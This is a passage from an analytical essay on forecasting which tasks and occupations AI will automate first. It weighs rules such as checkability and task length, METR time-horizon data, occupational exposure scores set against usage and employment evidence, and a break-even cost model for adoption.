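The latest evidence mostly supports the rule. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added open-ended tasks to a collection that had consisted mainly of problems a computer could grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI continued to improve exponentially on the checkable tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff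 judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are getting better at this kind of work too, and METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, against "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

OpenAI's internal figures fit less well with the idea that AI automates easily checked tasks first. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. Engineers can test whether this software is fast and gives the right output, so if checkability alone determined the order, these tasks should have come early.

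The rule is also hard to test fairly. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to score, and companies can then train on similar tasks, so the published results mostly cover work on which the rule predicts fast progress. Tasks can also become easier to check. Competition problems become easy to check once someone writes an answer key, and a company with enough at stake can pay experts to write scoring guides for legal memos, so the order of automation depends partly on who pays for the checking.

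### Short tasks before long ones

METR ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It times people on each task, runs AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Long tasks should be harder because they have more steps that can go wrong. If AI gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a ten-step task 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time.

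METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon on software and research tasks had doubled every seven months. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Forecasters have struggled to date this progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, one model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, thought the forecast much too conservative. Five-hour tasks still came before 24-hour ones, as almost everyone would have expected.

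Task length would be more useful if it could rank tasks whose difficulty people might disagree about, but the evidence that it can is mixed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. Tasks of almost the same length can therefore differ in difficulty by years of AI progress.

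Over some ranges, the time a task takes a human barely predicts how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. METR found other cases where a natural measure of a task's size doesn't predict its difficulty. AI is barely worse at answering questions about long videos than about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't add steps to the answer. The price of freelance coding jobs also didn't predict which ones OpenAI's o1 model could complete.

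Comparisons between whole fields are more informative because the gaps are so large. In early 2025, AI's time horizon was between 50 and 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and coding, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. Computer use was improving about as fast as the other fields, so it was roughly two years behind. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move METR's software horizons by a factor of 2.3. Errors of that size wouldn't reverse a 40-fold gap. But METR warns that its benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

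Real work also tends to be messier than the tasks METR uses. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap would not change the order if it were the same for every task, but some jobs depend on years of context while others consist of clean, self-contained assignments. A ranking by length alone will therefore put the jobs that depend on context too early.

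### Work with plenty of training data

AI systems learn from far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime, so they should do best where examples are abundant. This helps explain why they could write fluent text early, and why they could write software, which has huge public archives of code, before they could do most other professional work. Erdil expects the next tasks AI masters to be ones that resemble language in their evolutionary history but have lacked good training data until now.

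Ranking tasks by how much data is available has two weaknesses. First, developers can create more data by paying people to write examples or by having AI generate them. A program that plays Go against itself, for example, can produce as many games as it needs. Second, the supply of data depends partly on checkability, because generating data this way works best when a computer can separate good attempts from bad ones.

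Plentiful data may not be enough either. Tesla's cars have recorded far more driving than any person will ever do, but driving was the slowest-improving field in METR's comparison.

Schaal's index combines data with three other factors in a single score. Three AI models rated about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each factor, and a higher rating should mean that AI will find the task easier. The factors are:

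- how much people's performance varies, which is Erdil's proxy for evolution (PV)
- how little the task depends on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people can't put into words (TK)
- how much digital training data exists (DA)
- how small an advantage the brain's algorithms have over AI's (AG)

The score of an occupation is the weighted average

E = Σ w × ¼(PV + TK + DA + AG) ÷ Σ w

where the sum runs over the occupation's tasks and w is 2 for core tasks and 1 for the rest. Suppose an occupation has one core task with ratings of 2, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.5, and one minor task that averages 0.5. Its score is (2 × 1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 1.17.

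Management, STEM and science ranked as the most exposed groups, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Among individual occupations, online merchants and logistics analysts were near the top, and riggers and power-line installers near the bottom. How routine the work was made little difference. With other published measures held constant, an occupation one standard deviation higher in routine office work scored only 0.05 points higher, and an occupation one standard deviation higher in routine manual work scored 0.04 points lower.

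Schaal intends the index to stay useful as AI advances, because it doesn't depend on what current models can do. But the paper offers little evidence that the order is right. Schaal notes that the results match Erdil's predictions, which is unsurprising because the index is built on Erdil's theory. The instructions to the models used software debugging as an example of a task with abundant data, which could have pushed programming up the ranking. One of the three models rated only about 60% of the tasks and gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title. Schaal also gives all four ratings equal weight without a strong reason, and the ranking depends on that choice because the ratings for tacit knowledge tend to run opposite to the other three.

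### Where the rules disagree

Forecasters can learn most from tasks for which the rules lead to different predictions. The table below applies four of the rules to six kinds of work. The classifications are rough and made with hindsight, which favors the rules that suit current methods. The table omits task length because each kind of work includes both short and long tasks.

| Work | Routine first | Moravec's paradox | Easy to check first | Plentiful data first | What has happened |
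|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in photos | late | late | early | early | early |
| Writing software | late | early | early | early | early |
| Proving theorems | late | early | early | unclear | early |
| Driving | late | late | unclear | early | late |
| Legal writing | late | early | late | early | behind other text work |
| Designing tests of AI | late | early | late | late | late |

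Checkability does best, with no clear misses. Moravec's paradox is wrong about vision, law and test design, and the data rule is wrong about driving and law. The routine rule puts all six cases late, so it can't rank them. Six cases chosen after the event are weak evidence, but a forecaster who had to use one rule for desk work should probably choose checkability. Moravec's paradox is still useful for separating desk work from work that needs dexterity.

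### A rising tide

The entry for legal writing comes from the broadest measurement so far of how well AI does ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on 6,648 O\*NET tasks that involve text. People with experience of the job produced more than 60,000 evaluations, rating each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. AI scored 7 or more, meaning the manager could use the answer without edits, 60% of the time. It matched or beat an average worker 50% of the time and produced superior work 27% of the time.

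The researchers asked whether AI arrives as a "crashing wave" or a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, AI nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones, so each new model suddenly makes a narrow range of tasks feasible. In a rising tide, AI does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones and improves on all of them together.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered the models' log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to 53%. In about half of the job families, task length had no statistically significant effect. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter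 of 2025.

Mertens and colleagues reanalyzed METR's software data in the same way and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. METR's own curves for individual models are steeper still, at about −2.0 in the same units. Dropping the shortest software tasks barely changed the −1.08 slope, and mistakes in the reported task lengths could explain the gap between software and office work only if people were typically wrong by a factor of 5.5. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that software tasks have definite right answers while most office work is open-ended.

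The true slope for office work is probably steeper than −0.27, though, because raters who sometimes accept a bad memo or reject a good one make the curve look flatter. The researchers also put all the necessary information into the prompt and asked for no more than 700 words, which removes much of what makes a three-day task hard, such as finding files and consulting colleagues. In *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens told Murray that the success rates don't mean firms could automate the same share of tasks today.

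Even so, the difference in slopes matters a great deal for forecasting order. Suppose AI succeeds at 80% of tasks of some length. With METR's slope, it would succeed at only about 35% of software tasks ten times as long, so the shorter tasks would clearly have come first. With the slope for text tasks, it would succeed at about 75% of text tasks ten times as long.

At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, AI reaches a given success rate on a text task about nine months before it reaches that rate on a task ten times as long. But going from 20% to 80% success on either task takes seven to eight years. On software tasks, with METR's slope and a doubling time of four months, the lag between the shorter and longer task is about 13 months, and going from 20% to 80% takes only a year and a half. In the earlier model of waiting times, length therefore creates only a small gap in difficulty between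 text tasks, and the error specific to each task can easily reverse that gap. A forecaster should treat most text tasks as close to tied.

Success rates also varied only modestly by type of work, from 50% for legal tasks (based on just 600 ratings) to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. This nearly reverses Schaal's ranking, since AI did worse on the text tasks of managers, engineers and scientists than on those of mechanics and construction workers. The two results are compatible because the study left out purely physical tasks, and so tested AI on a mechanic's paperwork, while Schaal scored the whole job. The right order for tasks can therefore be the opposite of the right order for occupations.

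The standard a task must meet may matter more than any of this. At the study's pace, AI needs about four more years to go from 80% to 95% success on the same task, but it reaches the same success rate on a task ten times as long only nine months later. These estimates project little more than a year of data far into the future, so the exact figures could be well off. But if AI does improve this evenly across short and long tasks, it makes more sense to rank text tasks first by how much harm a mistake would do, and then by how long the work takes.

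## Exposure scores, and how well their rankings match actual use

A forecaster can classify six kinds of work by hand, but ordering several hundred occupations requires a number for each one. Economists have published such numbers, called exposure scores, since 2013. Mouchel and colleagues report that the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on frameworks of this kind, but warn that exposure is not a prediction of adoption or job losses. There is now enough data on AI use to check whether the occupations with the highest scores adopt AI first.

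### How researchers build the scores

Frey and Osborne started in 2013 by asking AI researchers whether technology could fully automate each of 70 occupations. They then chose nine O\*NET variables that measured things AI was bad at: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They fitted a statistical model to predict the researchers' answers from these variables, and used it to give every other occupation a probability of being automatable. Telemarketers and tax preparers got 0.99. The ranking therefore depends on 70 judgments and on what seemed hard to automate in 2013. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that it's unclear how accurately the model classifies occupations, and that generative AI has since made great progress on creative work.

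In 2018 Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock replaced the yes-or-no question with a 23-item rubric for how well machine learning suits a work activity. One item covers whether it matters that people believe the output came from a human. The researchers collected ratings through an online survey and averaged them across the activities in each occupation. The respondents knew the work but didn't necessarily know much about machine learning.

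Felten, Raj and Seamans score occupations by the abilities each one requires, rather than by asking people about tasks. They start from areas in which AI benchmarks show progress, such as image recognition and language modeling. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then judge how closely each area relates to the human abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores highly if it depends on abilities closely related to the areas where AI is improving. The researchers can update the score when AI improves in a new area, and did so in 2023 for language models and image generators.

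Webb uses a program to extract verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose, disease", from the titles of AI patents and look for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. Tasks with more overlap score higher. This method avoids relying on anyone's opinion of AI, but it misses whatever inventors don't patent, and a verb-noun pair can leave out most of a task's meaning.

The most widely used score comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 had people and GPT-4 rate O\*NET tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. This question is more precise than earlier ones, and the human and AI raters mostly agreed. But the raters had to imagine a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about recent events. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) found that policy work still relies on these 2023 ratings, while newer methods are used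 mostly by researchers. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores lose their validity quickly and need regular retesting.

More recent scores use records of what people do with AI. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analyzed about 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot from the first nine months of 2024. They matched each conversation to work activities in two ways, by what the user wanted to do and by what the AI did. Someone who asks how to print a document is trying to operate office equipment, for example, while the AI is training a person to use it. On each side, an occupation's score is

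a = Σ w × u × c × s

where the sum runs over the occupation's work activities and

- w is the activity's share of the occupation's work
- u is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise
- c is the share of those conversations in which the AI completed the user's task
- s is the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity.

The final score averages the two sides. Interpreters and translators come first. People often use Copilot for 98% of the activities in that job, Copilot completes the task 88% of the time, and it can help with at least a moderate part of the activity 57% of the time, which gives a score of 0.49. Passenger attendants come third because much of their job is giving people information, which Copilot does well. The job also requires someone to be on board, which the formula doesn't account for.

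*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines usage data with the 2023 ratings in a measure called observed exposure. The measure counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and people use Claude for it at work often enough to appear in the records. Use that fully automates a task gets full weight, and use that helps a person gets half weight.

The table shows occupations near the top and bottom of each ranking. The examples for the older scores come from the reviews by Epoch AI and by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

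| Score | Among the most exposed | Among the least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | telemarketers, insurance underwriters | recreational therapists, emergency management directors |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | concierges, mechanical drafters | massage therapists, animal scientists |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | genetic counselors, actuaries | dancers, masons |
| Webb | chemical engineers, optometrists | food preparation workers, mail carriers |
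| Eloundou and colleagues | survey researchers, translators | athletes, operators of farm equipment |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | translators, historians | dredge operators, bridge tenders |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | computer programmers, customer service representatives | cooks, lifeguards |

### One occupation's score, step by step

Under the rule of Eloundou and colleagues, a task gets 1 if a language model alone could halve the time, 0.5 if that would take additional software or the ability to handle images, and 0 otherwise. The score of an occupation is the weighted average of its tasks. Take an insurance claims clerk with four tasks (the time shares and ratings are invented):

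| Task | Share of working time | What could halve the time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to customers | 30% | a chatbot alone | 1 |
| Looking up and updating claims | 40% | AI connected to the firm's records | 0.5 |
| Assessing photos of damage | 10% | AI that handles images | 0.5 |
| Inspecting damaged property | 20% | nothing yet | 0 |

The score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55. It doesn't mean that AI could do 55% of the clerk's job or save 55% of the clerk's time.

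A language tutor might spend 45% of the time writing exercises, which a chatbot alone could speed up, and 55% teaching in person, which it couldn't. The tutor would score 0.45, behind the clerk's 0.55. But half the clerk's time goes on tasks that need extra software or images. If those tasks count for k instead of 0.5, the clerk scores 0.3 + 0.5k while the tutor's score stays the same, so the tutor comes first whenever k is below 0.3. Mouchel and colleagues report that the 2023 ratings put 41% of all tasks in this middle class and only 13.5% in the top one, so the same reversal can happen to many pairs of occupations.

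The score also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues weight tasks by whether O\*NET lists them as core or supplementary, Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate the time spent on each, and Mouchel and colleagues calculated time shares from O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task. If all four tasks counted equally, the clerk would score 0.5.

The clerk's observed exposure would be much lower. Suppose Claude's usage records contain many letters to customers but none of the clerk's other tasks, and that people mostly edit the letters together with Claude, which reduces their weight to 0.6. Observed exposure is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the firm later connected Claude to its claims records and let it update them on its own, observed exposure would rise by 0.4, to 0.58, but the clerk's 2023 score would still be 0.55.

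### How much the rankings disagree

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list the five most exposed occupations under each score. For the five scores from Frey and Osborne to Eloundou and colleagues, that makes 25 places, and 25 different occupations fill them. Animal scientists are in the top five under the 2023 ratings but near the bottom under the machine-learning rubric. Operators of water treatment plants get the maximum score from Webb's patents, and their score from Copilot conversations rounds to zero. Even the choice of method for reading patents changes the top of the list. Webb's top five includes astronomers and physicists, while a later patent score by Septiandri and colleagues, which compares whole passages of text, puts cardiovascular technicians first and sound engineering technicians second.

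Top-five lists exaggerate disagreement, because tiny differences in score can decide which occupations make the list. But Epoch AI compared whole sets of scores and still found little agreement. The closest pair of AI measures, the rubric and an early version of Felten's score, shared only 8% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.28. If the scores follow bell curves, measures this correlated put about 59% of pairs of occupations in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The other AI measures in the comparison were unrelated to one another.

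The scores also differ on whether AI will reach well-paid or badly paid work first. In the comparison by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Frey and Osborne's score has a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so it tends to put low-paid jobs first. The 2023 ratings (+0.42) and Felten's score (+0.54) tend to put high-paid jobs first. A government that planned retraining around Frey and Osborne's list would have focused on different people from one that used Felten's.

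Newer scores agree much better. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between their score and the 2023 ratings, and 0.91 when they compared broad groups of occupations. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found a correlation of 0.86 between the 2023 ratings and Felten's 2021 score. By the same conversion, those two scores agree on about 83% of pairs. They use very different methods, so their agreement looks like good evidence that both are right.

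Rai doubts the validity of exposure scores. Across 773 occupations, Felten's score and the 2023 ratings closely follow how much cognitive ability a job requires, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.70. Their correlations with manual ability are −0.91 and −0.83. Felten's method combines more than ten areas of AI, but a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation, so separating image recognition from language modeling adds little. Both scores are higher in better-paid jobs, but among jobs with equal cognitive content, higher scores go with lower pay. Webb's score is almost unrelated to the other two and only weakly related to cognitive content. That doesn't make it more accurate, and Rai notes that its own validity is untested.

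A score that mostly measures how cognitive a job is could still give the right order, since AI has reached cognitive work first. But the rule "screen work before physical work" gives most of that order without any score, including putting actuaries before masons. The scores are therefore useful to the extent that they correctly order screen jobs, such as actuaries, paralegals and court reporters.

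Exposure scores agree much less on the order of some pairs of occupations than on the overall ranking. Mouchel and colleagues gave seven AI models recent news, research and workplace data and had them rate the O\*NET tasks again. The new ranking as a whole stayed close to the 2023 one, but court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, reversing their order. Pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. The overall correlation can be high despite reversals of this size because most pairs among the 923 occupations are easy to order.

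### Does the order match actual use?

*AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven exposure measures with records of how people use Claude in 586 occupations. The rank correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.64. By the same rough conversion as before, the scores put between 67% and 73% of pairs of occupations in the right order. The ordinary correlations, which measure how well the amounts match, were lower, at 0.22 to 0.36, so even the best score explained only about 13% of the variation in use.

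The ordinary and rank correlations differ because use is extremely uneven. Programmers and software developers account for more than 13% of Claude use in the records. Computer programmers' use is more than 11 standard deviations above what their exposure predicts, nearly three times as far as the next occupation. An outlier that large badly distorts an ordinary correlation but barely affects a rank correlation, where programmers are first no matter how far ahead they are. This is decent evidence that the scores predict the order of use better than the amount.

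At the other extreme, proofreaders, payroll clerks, data entry keyers and legal secretaries used Claude much less than their scores predicted. Adhikari blames rigid payroll and document systems, compliance rules and limits on which tools employees may use. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't test them.

"Use by programmers" here includes use by people who aren't programmers, because Anthropic assigns each conversation to the O\*NET task it most resembles, and then to the occupation that lists the task. A student who asks for help with a bug therefore counts as a programmer. Tomlinson and colleagues classify conversations by general work activities because people in different occupations often do tasks that look identical. Adhikari also uses each occupation's share of all Claude use without dividing by the number of workers, which favors large occupations.

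In Adhikari's comparison, the score built from Copilot conversations had the lowest rank correlation of the seven, 0.49, while the 2023 human ratings reached 0.60. Surprisingly, judgments about what AI could do predicted the order of Claude use better than a score based on the use of another chatbot. Part of the reason may be that Copilot's users do far less programming than Claude's.

The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* was more favorable to exposure scores. It matched a week of Claude conversations from November 2025 to occupations and found very few with high exposure and low use, or the reverse. The main exception was managers, who had high exposure but fairly low use. The paper suggests privacy, lack of time and organizational culture as possible reasons. It concluded that exposure scores work, but sorting occupations into high and low is an easy test because it ignores the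 order within each group.

The best test uses a survey, because a survey includes people who never use a chatbot. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly in the first half of 2024, and compared their answers with an exposure index based on the same kind of question as the 2023 ratings. The share of workers who used AI at work rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Replacing the index with the 2023 human ratings gave the same pattern, slightly less precisely.

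About half of that relationship reflects who does the jobs and where. When Henseke adjusted only for country and demographics, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure went with 10.1 percentage points more use. Adjusting also for education, computer use, workplace and industry reduced the figure to 4.9 points. A forecaster may not need to remove these factors. The order is still right if exposed jobs get AI sooner partly because graduates with computers do them. But the score could mislead about exposed jobs whose workers lack these advantages. Henseke found that exposure was more strongly linked to use among workers with higher education, abstract tasks and a say in how their organization runs. Workplace size and the amount of routine work made no clear difference.

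The survey counts any use of AI, however small, so it doesn't measure how much work AI did. Three-quarters of the most exposed fifth weren't using AI.

### The gap between feasible and observed

The difference is just as large in computing, the field that has adopted AI fastest. Anthropic reports that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure covered only 33% in figures published in March 2026. In office and administrative work, the theoretical figure was 90%. About 30% of US workers had no observed exposure, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders.

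Some of the gap comes from law and procedure. The 2023 ratings class "authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed, which seems right as far as the technology goes, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of Claude doing it. Other tasks need special software or someone to check the output. The scores reflect little of these obstacles, or of what AI and labor cost. They are also based on the assumption that firms will keep organizing work as they do now. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that if a firm redesigns a process and a task disappears, the task's exposure score is no longer informative about the worker who did it.

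Still, the ratings sort tasks quite well at a coarse level. Tasks in the top class of the 2023 ratings make up 13.5% of all tasks but 68% of Claude use. Those in the middle class make up 41% of tasks and about 29% of use. The remaining 45% or so, rated as tasks AI can't speed up enough, account for 3% of use. The average task in the top class therefore gets about seven times as much use as one in the middle class, and about 75 times as much as one at the bottom. However, much of this use is programming, and it was predictable that people would rarely use a chatbot for physical tasks such as pruning trees.

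The ranking of data entry keyers depends on how use is measured. They are among the clearest cases of low use in Adhikari's comparison, but Massenkoff and McCrory rank them third, with 67% of their work covered. These results can both be right because Adhikari measured the occupation's share of all use, which is small, while Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure measures how much of the job appears in the usage records. That share is high for keyers because most of their job is one task, reading documents and entering the data.

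The two studies also used different records. Adhikari's came from the March 2025 release, which covered only the consumer chatbot. Massenkoff and McCrory added traffic from software that businesses connect directly to Claude, where they increasingly saw the main tasks of customer service representatives. If a firm automates its data entry this way, the chatbot's records may not show it. Some of the clerical shortfall that Adhikari attributes to slow adoption could therefore be automation that the data didn't cover. Customer service representatives rank second in observed exposure, behind programmers, so a forecaster should hesitate to rank clerical work lower just because chatbot records show little clerical use.

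### Whose conversations are in the records

Claude users are not a representative sample of workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52% of use by businesses. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Scores built from platform records correlated at most 0.41 with the AI use that workers reported in a national survey. That survey has few respondents in many detailed occupations, which would lower the correlation even if the platform scores were good, but probably not by enough to fully explain the weak match.

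The order also changes as the customers change. The first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 14 months apart, had a rank correlation of 0.85, but 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Some of that movement could come from AI reaching new kinds of work, but Yin and Ogut think it mostly reflects who was using Claude, since computing's share of use rose after Anthropic launched its coding tool.

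One proposed correction reweights the records so that each occupation counts in proportion to its employment. The top of the ranking then changes from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, and statistical assistants fall 340 places. The correction helps locate the most affected workers, but it is less suitable for forecasting which occupation AI will reach first. If a score consists only of conversation shares, reweighting it just reproduces the employment figures. Cashiers may have reached the top largely because there are so many of them.

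Testing a score against the usage records it was built from creates a further problem, because a score built from Claude use will match Claude use. Observed exposure also depends on the 2023 ratings, since its filter excludes any task they called infeasible. This is why those ratings seemed to do so well against Claude data. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares AI exposure with working conditions, makes the same point about a hybrid score of this kind, which can't serve as independent evidence of adoption because it includes theoretical exposure.

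One partial way around this is to test only on tasks that passed the filter. Comparisons between those tasks are hard, and the 2023 ratings were close to useless on them, getting 54% of pairs right. The new ratings by Mouchel and colleagues got between 64% and 67% right. The versions never fitted to Claude data scored 64% and 65%, so the improvement isn't just the result of training on the answers.

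Another test uses a different company's data. Tomlinson and colleagues had separately classified tasks as physical or not, and the new ratings ordered 87% to 92% of pairs across the two groups correctly, compared with 82% for the 2023 ratings. This test is cleaner but easier, since a rule that puts screen work before physical work would get every pair right by definition.

The improvement on tasks mostly disappears for whole occupations. The 2023 ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with observed exposure across 756 occupations, and every version of the new ratings scored between 0.69 and 0.70. Averaging over an occupation's tasks seems to cancel many of the errors that the new ratings correct. A forecaster who only needs to order occupations can probably use the old ratings without losing much accuracy, but newer ratings are better for ordering tasks.

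### Do the scores predict job losses?

Employment is a much harder test. The early rankings have had a decade or more to prove themselves, and the results are poor.

Studies reviewed by Epoch AI compared Frey and Osborne's ranking with O\*NET surveys, in which workers and experts rate how automated each job is. Automation reportedly increased more in jobs with higher scores. But the score added no information once the researchers accounted for simple facts about the job, such as whether equipment sets the pace of work. The surveys may also measure automation poorly. Reported automation was flat or falling after adjustment for other factors, possibly because workers stop thinking of familiar machines as automation.

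Forecasts about offshoring provide a similar warning. Massenkoff and McCrory recall a prominent attempt to rank jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad, which identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. Ten years later, most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. This refutes the implied job losses but not the ranking, since the vulnerable jobs could have grown more slowly than the rest. The US government's forecasts of growth by occupation have usually been right about the direction, but they have added little beyond what extending past trends would predict.

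Some older evidence supports AI exposure scores. Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2020 that companies more exposed to AI hired more people for AI jobs and fewer for the exposed roles. Epoch AI notes that this held under three scores, though less firmly for the machine-learning rubric. But the three scores differ widely on which occupations are exposed. If the same hiring data support all of them, we can't learn much from the data about which order is right.

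*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that the order matters for jobs. It uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month and sorts occupations into fifths by the 2023 ratings. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

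Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment grew by about 4% over the period in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% in the whole sample. So the scores distinguish occupations by what happened to their youngest workers, but there is little difference to predict yet among older workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, around the time of the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, and it shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires. That shrinkage fits Rai's criticism, because if the 2023 ratings largely measure how cognitive a job is, anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms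 and computing jobs.

Other studies find weaker effects. Massenkoff and McCrory saw no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed US workers, though their method could detect only changes of about one percentage point or more. They did find a 14% fall in the rate at which young people started exposed jobs, but it was barely statistically significant. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the economic effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. Henseke found no detectable effect of AI on whether European workers gained or lost tasks through technology, though the survey data are from 2024, when only 12% of the workers used AI.

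The results can also depend on where the exposure score comes from. Yin and Ogut ran the same analysis of US employment with ten scores based on platform records, and the largest estimated effect was 1.9 times the smallest. Employment fell in more exposed jobs when they built observed exposure from records of Claude's consumer service. With business customers' records, the estimate had the opposite sign but wasn't statistically significant. Weighting occupations by their employment shrank the estimated effect for the Anthropic-based score by 93%, making it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

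The main result for young workers doesn't have this weakness, because the 2023 ratings don't depend on who uses Claude. But one of the most useful findings for a forecaster does depend on that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. If that holds up in records from other companies, two occupations with the same exposure score can have quite different prospects, and a forecaster predicting the order of job losses should look first at how people in each occupation use AI.

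## Adjusting the order for cost and profit

Exposure scores don't measure whether AI would save a firm money, which is what matters most to the firm. A firm can go years without adopting a system that works because too few of its employees do the task or because their wages are low. American farmers likewise planted hybrid corn earliest where it was most profitable. A forecaster who has ranked tasks by when AI will be able to do them therefore needs to adjust that ranking for cost before using it to predict adoption.

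### The break-even rule

AI pays in a firm if the wages it saves exceed all of its costs:

N × S > F + N × (R + K)

N is the number of workers who do the task, and S is the wages saved per worker in a year. F is the yearly cost of building the system and fitting it into the firm, which is the same however many workers there are. R is the cost per worker of running the system, and K is the cost per worker of checking its output. Rearranging gives the smallest workforce for which AI pays:

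N > F ÷ (S − R − K)

Suppose a system that books appointments for dentists costs $60,000 a year. It saves $10,000 of each receptionist's wages, but running and checking it costs $2,000 per receptionist, which leaves $8,000. Dividing $60,000 by $8,000 gives 7.5, so a practice needs at least eight receptionists for the system to save money, and a practice with two won't buy it.

Now suppose that assessing insurance claims is harder for AI. The system costs $300,000 a year and saves only $5,000 per clerk after running costs and checking, so it breaks even at 60 clerks. An insurer with 200 clerks will buy it at once. The small dental practice will wait until its system costs less than $16,000 a year, which takes six years if the price falls by 20% a year. The harder task goes first because the people who do it work together in large numbers. (All of these figures are invented.)

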